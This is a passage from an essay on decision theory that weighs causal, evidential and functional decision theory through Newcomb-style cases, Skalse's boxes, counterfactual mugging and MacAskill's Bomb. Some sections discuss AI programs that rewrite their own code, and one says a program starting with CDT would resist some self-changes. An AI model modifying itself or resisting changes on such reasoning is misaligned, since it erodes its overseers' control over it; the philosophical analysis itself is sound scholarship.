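Greene's own condition is "theory-extensionality", which requires that the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. His example of a problem that fails is a demon who kills people for using CDT. Counting those deaths against CDT would be like preferring a placebo to a flu treatment because someone had poisoned all and only the patients who received the treatment. Newcomb's problem passes because the predictor is reliable just in that she tends to forecast one-boxing when it will occur, and we can describe that tendency without mentioning anyone's theory. The problems with her transparent boxes and the blackmailer's program pass for the same reason.

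Greene requires more of a test than theory-extensionality. Soares and Fallenstein describe a second threat, "retro blackmail", in which the researcher has stolen a copy of the AI system's *original* code. After the theft, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself so that it would never pay. Soares and Fallenstein want it to do so, since the researcher could then deduce from the original code that the system would rewrite itself and refuse. A system that reasons causally has no reason to rewrite itself, because doing so can't change the code he stole. The payoffs depend only on what the researcher expects the system to do, so the problem seems fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. On Greene's approach, however, it is no better a test than a problem based on a forecast made before the agent was born, because a theory adopted after the theft can't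 affect what the researcher expects.

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Some causal theorists still insist that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for being irrational. As Yudkowsky describes their view, the predictor is no different from a superintelligence that pays people to believe the sky is green, and the million is a bribe to give up one's reason. Yudkowsky and Soares add the example of "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would be rich if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else, but that would be no reason to adopt the theory.

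Newcomb's predictor rewards people for the choice it predicts, whatever their reasons. If someone takes only the opaque box because her horoscope told her to, and the predictor foresees this, she gets the same million as an evidential theorist. A judge who gave money only to evidential theorists would give her nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it begs the question to dismiss a new theory by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. That might explain why a theory already known to be bad does well in one odd case, but the dispute here is about whether one-boxing is irrational.

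Greene agrees that the complaint is false if it means that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. But he doubts that Gibbard, Harper and Lewis meant this, and reads them as saying only that the predictor rewards people she expects to one-box, and that one-boxing happens to be irrational. If so, he thinks causal theorists should accept that rational agents end up worse off and stop blaming the predictor.

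This milder claim is compatible with every definition of fairness so far. Each definition limits what the payoffs may depend on, but leaves open whether to compare a two-boxer with one-boxers or with how she would have done had she one-boxed with the same box contents. A causal theorist can therefore agree that Newcomb's problem is fair but deny that ending up with less than one-boxers counts against the two-boxer, using the familiar argument that one-boxers had more money available to them.

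She can also question Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an agent may be unable to choose her decision procedure but can choose what she does. If she follows CDT faithfully, the procedure settles what she does, so she is no freer to take one box than to stop following CDT. The difference between the predictor and the judge is therefore in whom else they would treat the same way, not in what she is free to change.

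### Has FDT ever lost a fair problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. They take this as a promising sign that some theory might do at least as well as every other theory on all fair problems, provided someone can define fairness satisfactorily.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention a game that seems unfair to Fiona, who follows FDT, even though the punishment depends only on what a player does. Someone makes a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with a causal theorist's result in a game where he must act differently from a copy of himself. They admit that they don't know a general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

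Similar cases came out of an online discussion of timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT. In one, the predictor simulates a follower of FDT facing this same problem, whoever the actual player is, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated player takes only that box. The other box holds $1,000 as usual. A follower of FDT knows that her algorithm determines the simulated choice as well as her own, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Everyone else can work out that the opaque box is full, take both and get $1,001,000.

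FDT still loses if we change the problem so that the predictor treats the two theories alike, and so can't be accused of singling out FDT as the judge singled out CDT. In this version, she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a follower of FDT or a follower of CDT. The simulated follower of CDT takes both boxes, which leaves the opaque box empty. The real follower of FDT takes one box, which averages 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000. If her algorithm chose both boxes, the opaque box would be empty on either result of the coin, and she would get only $1,000. The real follower of CDT takes both boxes and averages $500,000 + $1,000 = $501,000, so FDT loses by $1,000, even though swapping the names of the theories in the rules would change nothing. FDT's defenders can fairly say that the follower of CDT wins only because followers of FDT take one box, since the opaque box would always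 be empty if both simulated players took both, but that doesn't show that the rules are unfair.

A larger loss is possible with ten boxes, of which a player may take one. The predictor works out how likely a follower of FDT is to take each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, or in the lowest-numbered of these if several tie. Her chance of finding the money is therefore the probability of her least likely choice, so she does best by giving every box a 10% chance, which is worth $100,000 on average. The predictor then puts the money in box 1, and anyone who follows another theory and can reconstruct this reasoning takes box 1 and gets $1,000,000.

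### A problem case for every theory

Skalse turned this kind of trick into a general method that can be applied to any decision theory X. An agent may take either a clear box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes worked out whether X permits taking the opaque box in this situation. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and contains $2,000 if X does not. The agent knows all this.

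Assume that X always permits at least one option. Skalse notes that some theories don't, such as the version of EDT that permits only choices the agent would still endorse after settling on them. X can then give three verdicts:

| What X permits | Opaque box | Follower of X gets | Someone else could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clear box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | empty | $0 | $1,000 |
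| Either box | empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

Under the first two verdicts, followers of a rival theory Y that gives the opposite advice earn $1,000 more. Under the third, Y recommends the clear box. A follower of X may also take the clear box and do as well as anyone, but X permits her to take the empty one, so following X doesn't guarantee that nobody does better. Adding a clause to X that requires the clear box here would make it a new theory, and Skalse would build a new problem for it. If the theory's advice depends on the agent's initial probabilities, he would write those into the rules too.

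FDT recommends taking the clear box, which holds $1,000, because the opaque box would be empty if the algorithm's output were "opaque". A follower of FDT therefore leaves the opaque box behind, though she can work out that it holds $2,000. A follower of CDT who plays the game set up for FDT makes the same deduction and takes the $2,000.

In the game set up for CDT, a follower of CDT cannot know what her own theory permits. If she knew, she would also know what the opaque box contains. If it contained $2,000, CDT would recommend taking it, but then the rules would have required it to be empty. If it were empty, CDT would recommend taking only the clear box, but then the rules would have required the opaque box to be full. Whatever CDT does permit, she may end up with $1,000 less than someone else.

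### Can we rule it out?

It is hard to find a principle that excludes Skalse's problem as unfair. The person who sets up the boxes need not know who will play or what theory they follow, so he isn't punishing anyone for following X. The problem is also winnable, because one of the available choices pays more than the one X recommends. The causal theorist's usual excuse fails too, because every player faces the same boxes with the same contents. Newcomb's problem requires someone who can predict people, but this one requires only someone who can compute what X recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to follow X.

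The comparison with the earlier cases is awkward for one-boxers:

| | Only the player's act affects her payoff | The player's theory never affects her payoff except through what she does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge who fines followers of CDT | no | no |
| Newcomb's problem | no | yes |
| Transparent Newcomb problem | no | yes |
| Mechanical blackmail | no | yes |
| Acting differently from Fiona's copy | yes | yes |
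| Skalse's boxes | yes | yes |

Skalse's boxes pass the strict test that Newcomb's problem failed. A rule against problems whose descriptions mention a decision theory would exclude the boxes, but it could also exclude Newcomb's problem, because the predictor might work by finding out which theory a player follows and calculating what it recommends. Excluding her would rule out the best-known evidence against CDT. If we allowed her because she uses the theory only to predict an act, we would have to explain why Skalse's use of X is different.

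### When do two people face the same problem?

Another response is that followers of X and Y aren't facing the same problem, even in front of the same boxes. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two people's problems might be equivalent:

- They are *physically equivalent* if the possible states and acts are the same, the acts have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities.
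- They are *experientially equivalent* if the two people observe the same things before choosing.
- They are *epistemically equivalent* if the two people assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

In Skalse's game, followers of X and Y face problems that are physically and experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent. Suppose that X permits only the clear box, and that each player knows which theory she follows. Taking the opaque box would give a follower of X evidence that X permits it and hence that it is empty, but it would give a follower of Y no evidence about X. If a comparison is fair only between people in the same epistemic state, Y hasn't beaten X.

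Skalse thinks this response could work, but it would also disqualify many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. Followers of EDT and CDT who know their own theories also have different beliefs about the opaque box, so the greater wealth of EDT's followers would no longer count against CDT. The comparison would be fair only between agents who can't predict their own choices, which is an odd restriction to place on ideally rational people.

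The condition is even stricter than that, because it covers every proposition, including "I follow EDT". Two people who know they follow different theories always disagree about that one. Taken literally, epistemic equivalence would rule out comparing them in any problem, even the student's choice about studying for his exam.

Evidential theorists could use a looser condition against Wells's game, requiring only that the players agree on how likely each state is *given* each choice. This would keep Newcomb's problem as a fair test but rule out Skalse's game, where the follower of X thinks the opaque box would be empty if she took it, while the follower of Y knows it is full. That would suit a one-boxer, but a causal theorist still has no reason to let EDT's probabilities decide which problems are the same.

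Skalse's remaining response is that both players face the same problem, and X is right to recommend the clear box even though Y's followers get more. Similarly, people who buy a winning lottery ticket get more than people who sensibly didn't buy one. The analogy is imperfect, because nobody can foresee which ticket will win, whereas the player can deduce what is in the opaque box. The better defence of X is that its followers get $1,000 if it recommends the clear box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one. Yet we would hardly call a follower of Y irrational for taking a box that she knows contains $2,000. The rational choice in the same problem would then depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two players face different problems after all.

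### What could still be true of the best theory

If people with the same boxes and the same information face the same problem, then every theory's followers do worse than someone else in some fair problem. Yudkowsky and Soares could retreat to the weaker claim that FDT always gives its followers the best result *they* could have had. In Skalse's game its followers get $1,000, and they would have got nothing if their algorithm had returned the other answer. But this judges FDT by the hypotheticals FDT itself uses. A causal theorist will reply that a follower of FDT could have had $2,000 by reaching for the other box.

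If Skalse's boxes seem too far-fetched to matter, we could weight each problem by how likely people are to meet it and prefer the theory with the best average. Greene proposes something similar for agents with limited time and brainpower, comparing theories by their weighted average success over a stipulated set of problems. As with the termite letters, the winner depends on how often each problem comes up. FDT gets $979,000 more than CDT in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 less in Skalse's game set up for FDT, so CDT has the better average only if people meet that game more than 979 times as often. If the sums in Skalse's boxes were a thousand times larger, CDT would have the better average even if people met the two problems equally often.

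The likelihoods may also depend on which theory is popular. Nobody would go to the trouble of copying Fiona to exploit people who choose as she does unless there were many of them. A theory with few followers might therefore have a good record only because nobody has tried to exploit them.

Weighting would also count the judge's fines against CDT. In a country where courts routinely fined people for using CDT, the theory would have a poor average. The fines would be a good reason to stop using it, but they would not be evidence about the quality of its advice. To leave them out of the average, we would first need a definition of fairness, and the definitions that exclude the judge do not exclude Skalse's boxes.

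## Should a theory be judged from inside the choice or from outside it?

Parfit's hitchhiker does better by $1,000 if he keeps his money once he has reached town, but while he is still in the desert, it is far better for him to be someone who will pay. The first judgement is made from inside the choice, by an agent who must act on what she now knows, and the second from outside it, by a designer or an earlier self who settles how she will choose before the facts are known. Sjölander's policy-maker, who picks a theory for a whole population, also stands outside the choice. Causal theorists mostly judge from inside and defenders of FDT mostly from outside, so it matters whether either side can justify its standpoint.

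### Paying after the coin has landed

The hitchhiker gets a ride for his $1,000, but in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the person who pays gets nothing. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on what she does.

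Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Omega doesn't need to be infallible. If its forecasts are right with probability *q*, paying is worth 5,000*q* − 50 and refusing 5,000(1 − *q*), so paying is the better policy whenever *q* exceeds 0.505. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings her nothing.

If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that she first hears of the game after the coin has landed. CDT and EDT then recommend refusing, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains, while updateless decision theory recommends paying. FDT also recommends paying, by the formula given earlier, because its follower doesn't update on the tails before comparing outputs. Even the weakened transfer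 principle, which let the hitchhiker pay because his disposition had left him better off, gives her no reason to pay, since on tails being a payer has only cost her $100.

One of Nesov's readers offered a more everyday version. Two lottery tickets remain, one of which wins $10,000. A man is out when the seller calls, so his neighbour buys a ticket for him for $100. It loses, and the neighbour asks the man to repay him. Some readers thought he should, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when the neighbour bought it. Others pointed out that the case differs from Omega's because the man has a friendship to look after and nothing in the story makes the prize depend on his willingness to repay. These differences seem large enough to justify repaying the neighbour but refusing Omega.

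A symmetrical version of the case avoids the objection that the payer has already lost the coin toss. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. Payers end up with $9,900 for certain and refusers with nothing. A causal agent still refuses, because her payment has no effect on what she would have done had the coin landed differently. This is a good argument for anyone who already dislikes two-boxing, but it makes the case very similar to Newcomb's problem. Nesov's original was distinctive because the payer knows she will never see the benefit.

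### A box with a bomb in it

In MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent who follows the outside view loses much more than $100. She must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict her choice, and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining that the simulation took Right and so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

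CDT and EDT recommend taking Right. FDT recommends Left. To see why, suppose that the simulated agent also saw a bomb in Left, and compare what happens to agents with different policies for that situation:

| On seeing a bomb in Left, she would | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| take Left | no bomb, so she takes Left for free | bomb, so she burns to death |
| take Right | bomb, so she pays $100 | no bomb, so she takes Left for free |

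If burning to death is as bad as losing *L* dollars, a policy of taking Left costs *L* / 10²⁴ on average, and a policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Left is cheaper unless *L* is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. FDT can also recommend Left when the predictor is much less accurate. If *L* is $10,000,000, it does so whenever the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases.

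The supposition about what the simulation saw is needed. One of MacAskill's readers noted that if the simulated agent saw no bomb, she would have taken Left. In that case, a real agent who sees a bomb can infer that the predictor made a mistake, and her response to the bomb had no influence on the prediction, so even updateless decision theory recommends Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) closes this gap by restating the problem with transparent boxes and having Omega predict what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

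MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the utility of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. Expected utility theory exists to deal with uncertainty, and here there is none. If someone objects that nobody is ever entirely certain of such things, he says a similar principle would hold for people who are very nearly certain.

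Guaranteed Payoffs is an attractive principle, but besides burning, it rules out leaving the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem and paying the driver once one is safely in town. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay therefore can't use it against FDT. She can still use the weakened transfer principle to distinguish the hitchhiker's case from the bomb case, since the hitchhiker is probably alive because he is disposed to pay, whereas the woman in front of the bomb would have lost only $100 had she been disposed to take Right.

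### What the defenders reply

Demski, in his reply beneath the essay, denies that the recommendation is bizarre. He says the error rate in the description of Bomb implies that things could have gone otherwise. In his view, anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". We then judge agents by how well they deal with that construction. If we send many agents through Bomb, those who would take Left nearly always avoid both paying and burning.

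The woman in front of the bomb is then like a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost, which makes the policy look sensible. But she can still pay $100 and live, whereas the gambler has no decision left to make about the bet. The dispute is about whether she should stick to the policy after its gamble has failed.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT on the ground that the agent and the predictor compute the same function. If the simulation ran the agent's own decision procedure, she shouldn't imagine choosing Left while the simulation chose Right. This is a strong reply in the original Newcomb problem, where she doesn't know what the predictor forecast. But in the bomb case, she knows from the note that the simulation chose Right. If she takes Left, her choice differs from the simulation's, however rarely that happens.

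She might also be the simulation. If the simulated agent sees exactly what the real one sees, neither can tell which she is, and the simulation's choice does affect whether the real agent meets a bomb. The reader who raised the point about what the simulation saw thought this still wouldn't justify Left for a selfish person, because a simulation gains nothing for herself by sparing someone else, and the real woman would lose her life. He said updateless decision theory in effect makes an agent care about her copies. He thought this might be fine for an artificial agent, whose designers can choose its values, but wrong for humans who don't have those values.

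### What would an engineer build?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, FDT, with the case of a man who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The man knows that nothing like this will happen to him again. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. FDT can recommend refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the man *is* being blackmailed and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that he can't prove his judgement from neutral premises, and says that Yudkowsky and Soares can't prove theirs either.

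Schwarz concedes that the outside view makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets the most utility over its whole life. The engineer would count the blackmail the agent avoids as well as the blackmail it faces. But Schwarz would rather compare theories across many decision problems without regard to how the agents got into them, and by that standard selfish followers of CDT usually do better. One defender of FDT replied that thought experiments are like the tests programmers run on code, and that we can write each problem as a program, feed it each theory's strategy and read off the score. Schwarz answered that somebody still has to decide which results count as passing.

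The engineer's standpoint doesn't always favour FDT. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, the man would probably never have existed, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So FDT tells him to have the child. An engineer designing only the son would want him to follow CDT and stay childless, because no feature of the son can change what the father did.

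Some readers thought the story incoherent, since the father would have needed a similar reason to have children, and so would his own father. Schwarz replied that the son needs only some reason to believe that his father's choice was the same. If that reply works, FDT isn't simply the advice a well-informed designer would give. A designer considers the effects of building this agent, while an agent following FDT considers everything that depends on its algorithm, including the choices of people the designer can't affect.

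A designer can also change what agents want. In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose each cares about the other's years as much as her own. If the other stays silent, they serve two years in total if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. So a causal agent who cares about the other prisoner has good reason to stay silent. Similarly, a blackmailer would have little reason to threaten a man too proud to pay. Schwarz would build causal agents who care about others, though he accepts that they would still take both of Newcomb's boxes. A critic complained that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy. The complaint is reasonable if we want a theory that works for any goals,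 but it doesn't help someone who argues for FDT from what a designer would build, because a designer chooses the agent's goals as well as its strategy.

### Theories that recommend their own replacement

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) may have to redesign itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that can rewrite itself and expects someone to copy it. It will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the program leaves itself alone, both copies will reason causally, defect and get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

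Suppose the program misses this chance and gets another just after it is copied. Its copy now cooperates with some probability *p* that the program can't affect. Cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so CDT recommends no change. The program wants the same things as before and has learned nothing surprising, so the only difference is in what it can cause.

A causal agent that could rewrite itself would build a successor that chooses, from then on, in whatever way the agent had causal reason to want at the moment of the rewrite. If the rewrite happened on Monday, the successor would take one box from a predictor who scanned it on Tuesday, but both boxes from one who had scanned it on Sunday. In the retro blackmail case, a researcher stole the program's code before it could change. Paying him costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so a causal program that is sure he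 expects it to pay would spend up to $49 million to avoid becoming a program that refuses.

A theory is reflectively stable if its followers would not choose to replace it with another. CDT isn't, and Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT has a similar problem. They regard this as a serious defect, at least in a theory meant to guide machines that can rewrite themselves. An intelligent program that started with CDT would make only some of the needed improvements to itself and would resist the rest.

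Causal theorists can answer that choosing what to build is one more act, and that CDT evaluates it correctly. Rewriting the program before it is copied causes two programs to cooperate, whereas rewriting it afterwards would cause only one to do so. Soares and Fallenstein themselves point out that CDT recommends building agents that refuse blackmail, even though it recommends paying once the threat has been made. These recommendations are consistent. A house seller can likewise be wise to hire a stubborn agent without thinking that stubbornness is wise, because she wants only the agent's reputation for it.

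A decision theory isn't fatally flawed just because it is unstable, meaning that it sometimes recommends its own replacement. CDT, EDT and FDT would all do that if somebody offered their followers enough money to drop them. Stability isn't much of an achievement by itself either, since a theory that told people to take the alphabetically first option and never to change theories would be perfectly stable. The objection to CDT has to be the narrower one that it recommends its own replacement even when others respond only to what the agent would do, and not to which theory she follows. A causal agent will therefore sometimes pay to stop her later self from following CDT. But unless her earlier self has some authority over the later choice, this doesn't show that her later self chooses badly.

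### Does an earlier self have any authority?

Brian Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) that we assess the rationality of a person at a time, or "time-slice", rather than of a person extended through time. He holds that, for this purpose, the relation between you now and you last year isn't importantly different from the relation between you and somebody else. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's later book, divides the view into two claims. The first, Synchronicity, is that all requirements of rationality concern how a person is at a single time. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

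Hedden gives two reasons, neither of which comes from Newcomb's problem. The first is that philosophers have long struggled with cases in which it is unclear whether an earlier and a later person are the same, such as when a person divides in two. If rationality depended on the answer, we couldn't say what either of the resulting people should believe until we had solved a puzzle in metaphysics. The second is a modest internalism, on which what it is rational for someone to think depends on what is available from her own perspective, and a plan she has entirely forgotten isn't available to her.

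The view conflicts with two familiar principles about belief. One is Conditionalization, the rule for updating your old degrees of belief when you get new evidence. Hedden would replace it with a norm about what to believe given your present evidence. The other is Reflection, the rule that you should defer to the beliefs you expect to have later. He would replace it with a norm of deferring to anyone you take to be an expert.

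In *Against dynamic consistency*, Anthony DiGiovanni uses time-slice rationality to explain his doubts about updateless decision theory and about the demand that a person's choices at different times fit together. He presents it as a standard for what counts as winning, so an agent can meet it without believing in it. By this standard, the woman in Nesov's case has no reason to pay. Her earlier self, before the coin toss, would have wanted her to, but that self has no more claim on her $100 than a stranger has. She also has no reason to defer to her earlier self as an expert, since her earlier self didn't know how the coin would land.

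Critics have defended some requirements that extend through time. Podgorski argued in 2016 that we assess processes such as reasoning, which take time. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, found Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allowed that there might be requirements on such processes if they derive from more basic requirements on single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for a norm of filling in partial plans. Under this norm, someone who has decided to spend the summer in France ought at some point to work out how to get there.

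Even if these critics are right, that doesn't show that Nesov's agent should pay Omega. A norm about plans applies to people who have made one, and she never did. To conclude that she should pay, one must hold that she is bound by the plan she *would* have made from a standpoint she never occupied. Time-slice rationality is a coherent reason to reject that, but it will be unwelcome to anyone who thinks people should keep resolutions even when it no longer suits them.

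### How much should the outsider know?

If we reject Hedden's view and judge policies from outside, we still have to say what the person outside knows. One of Nesov's readers raised this difficulty almost at once by inventing a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Let *p* be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so refusing is the better policy if *p* is above about 0.33. If the two predictors are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475.

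The argument for paying requires the agent to set aside her knowledge that the coin landed tails, so it is not enough to reply that she can ignore No-mega because she has met Omega. If she uses everything she knows, she should refuse. If she reasons as if she did not yet know which predictor she would meet, the answer depends on how likely each seemed. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 only if she takes Omega's offer into account but not the result of the toss.

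Defenders of paying can say that once the agent has met Omega and heard its offer, she is facing Omega's problem, and No-mega is part of a different one. Demski's constructions would support the same reply, since a problem that specifies a fair coin also specifies the odds by which to judge it. This reply works when a thought experiment includes everything relevant. Outside philosophy, nobody supplies the construction, and the same demand for $100 could follow many different histories.

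Judging from the viewpoint of an actual earlier self isn't much better. Few people would want to live by the policies they would have chosen at ten, when their beliefs may have been ignorant or superstitious. If we give the ten-year-old better information, we have to decide which information, and we can't reveal how the coin lands. The problem is worse if Omega bets on whether some distant digit of pi is odd instead of tossing a coin. The digit isn't a matter of chance, so an outsider who sees even odds has to be ignorant of some arithmetic but still know enough to work out which policy is best.

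Yudkowsky and Soares argued that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that it depends on what the parent knows. If long-dead predictors have filled opaque boxes and he doesn't know what is in them, he would hope his daughter follows EDT or FDT. If he knows the contents and she doesn't, he would hope she follows CDT, because she would take both boxes and leave with $1,000 more.

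## Is a decision theory a standard for choices or a method of choosing?

A parent may believe that CDT is the correct account of rational choice and still hope his daughter follows FDT. He wants her to do well, and people who choose as FDT recommends tend to get more from predictors. Whether his belief and his hope are compatible depends on a distinction from moral philosophy between a standard that determines which choices are right and a method for reaching them.

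### Playing to win

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, describes a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning makes him play badly. A coach tells him to think less about winning and more about the game. He comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake and plays better. Winning is still a standard by which he judges the new approach, since he would have given that approach up if his game hadn't improved, but thinking about winning while he played made him play worse.

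Philosophers call the standard a criterion of rightness and the method a decision procedure. In decision theory, a criterion determines which choices are rational, whether or not anyone reasons by it, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose.

The distinction became prominent in a defence of act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Critics complained that nobody could live by it. They argued that someone who stops to compare the benefits of saving a drowning man with those of leaving him has in effect decided to let him drown. They also argued that calculating is itself an act, so a consistent utilitarian would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure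 for making decisions. The right act may be the one with the best results even if estimating and comparing results is a hopeless way to find it. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls a view that separates the account from the procedure "indirect utilitarianism".

Bales's *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), the Polish version of the paper, discusses an objection from Richard Brandt that resembles the twin prisoner's dilemma. The government asks a Frenchman in wartime England to heat his room to no more than 50°F. He reasons that most people will comply, that the little extra gas he uses won't affect the war, and that he would be much more comfortable at 70°F. If everyone reasoned like this, the country would lose the war. Bales thinks this counts only against the Frenchman's method and leaves open what makes an act right. A causal theorist can likewise say that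 twins who both defect are using a poor method, even though each twin does better by defecting.

Railton accepts that a good method, or a good character, will sometimes produce wrong acts. In his example, Juan and his wife Linda live apart and usually meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip, though he knows he would do more good by giving the fare to a charity that would dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says Juan acts wrongly but may be right to have the character that leads him to make the trip. If he were less devoted to Linda, he might become cynical and do less good over his life. A causal theorist likewise says that a hitchhiker who pays his driver chooses wrongly but may be right to be the kind of person who pays.

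### Two claims under one name

Ben Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to CDT, has suggested a notation for the two things people mean by "CDT". R_CDT is the claim that a choice is rational only if its causal effects have the highest expected value. P_CDT is a procedure that produces only choices that are rational by R_CDT. He thinks philosophers usually mean R_CDT when they discuss CDT, while people interested in designing AI systems usually mean P_CDT. We can define R_FDT and P_FDT in the same way.

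Someone who believes R_CDT need not recommend P_CDT, since adopting a procedure is itself an act that R_CDT applies to. Suppose an agent who would otherwise take both boxes learns that a 99% accurate predictor will scan her tomorrow. Training that reliably turned her into a one-boxer today would raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so by R_CDT she should pay up to $979,000 for it.

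Several arguments for FDT therefore support something that a believer in R_CDT already accepts:

| Argument for FDT | What it supports | Can someone who believes R_CDT accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of FDT leave Newcomb's problem richer | adopting P_FDT before the forecast | yes |
| A causal agent would precommit to leaving the $1,000 in the transparent problem | binding oneself before the forecast | yes |
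| A causal program would rewrite itself before someone copies it | installing a procedure other than P_CDT | yes |
| If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it | R_FDT, when FDT's disposition is the best one to have | no |
| One shouldn't imagine a different choice while holding fixed a competent forecast of it | R_FDT | no |

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that FDT's defenders measure the rationality of a *pattern* of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. That measure can favour P_FDT, because following a procedure produces a pattern. To reach R_FDT, they need a further premise about single choices. Garfinkel formulates such a premise for a close relative of FDT: a choice is rational only if the agent would have made it by following the procedure that brings the most expected value when followed consistently over a lifetime. By this criterion,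 it is rational to leave the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem. Causal theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer, but that doesn't show that the criterion is true.

Some defenders of FDT deny that it is only a procedure. They say the word "functional" in its name refers to which choice an agent makes in each situation, however she works it out. A follower of FDT can cooperate with someone who reaches the same answers by different steps. This seems a fair reading of the theory, and it answers MacAskill's complaint that FDT and CDT aren't rivals. It also means only the last two rows of the table bear on whether FDT is true.

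We also can't avoid the dispute about criteria by asking which procedure to adopt instead, because R_CDT and R_FDT differ on whether a program should rewrite itself once someone has copied it.

### Theories that are better not believed

A theory is self-effacing if it implies that its followers should stop believing it. R_CDT need not be self-effacing, because Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxing whatever people believe about it. An agent might train herself to take one box while still thinking it irrational. Whether she could keep this up depends on her psychology.

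Suppose Parfit's hitchhiker has resolved to pay, but there is a 5% chance that he will talk himself out of it in town if he still believes R_CDT. The driver is 99% accurate in predicting what he will actually do. Being someone who pays is worth $979,010 more to him than being someone who refuses, so the belief costs him 0.05 × $979,010, or about $48,950. If a pill that removes the belief costs less than that, by R_CDT he should take it.

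Parfit holds that the correct theory of rationality might be self-effacing. Railton defends the same possibility in ethics by imagining an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people do not use a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton concludes that a theory can be true even when we ought not to accept it. This seems right, since a demon could also punish belief in arithmetic without making arithmetic false.

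Bernard Williams thought that consequentialism was in grave trouble if people had to stop reasoning by it in important parts of their lives. Other critics have proposed a publicity condition, under which people must always be able to recognise a true ethical theory and teach it openly without violating it. Railton replies that this condition begs the question against consequentialists, because it exempts adopting and teaching a theory from being judged by their results. One might expect people who live together to share a public morality, but the condition is even harder to impose on a theory of individual rationality, which also applies to people who have nobody to teach, such as a hitchhiker alone in the desert.

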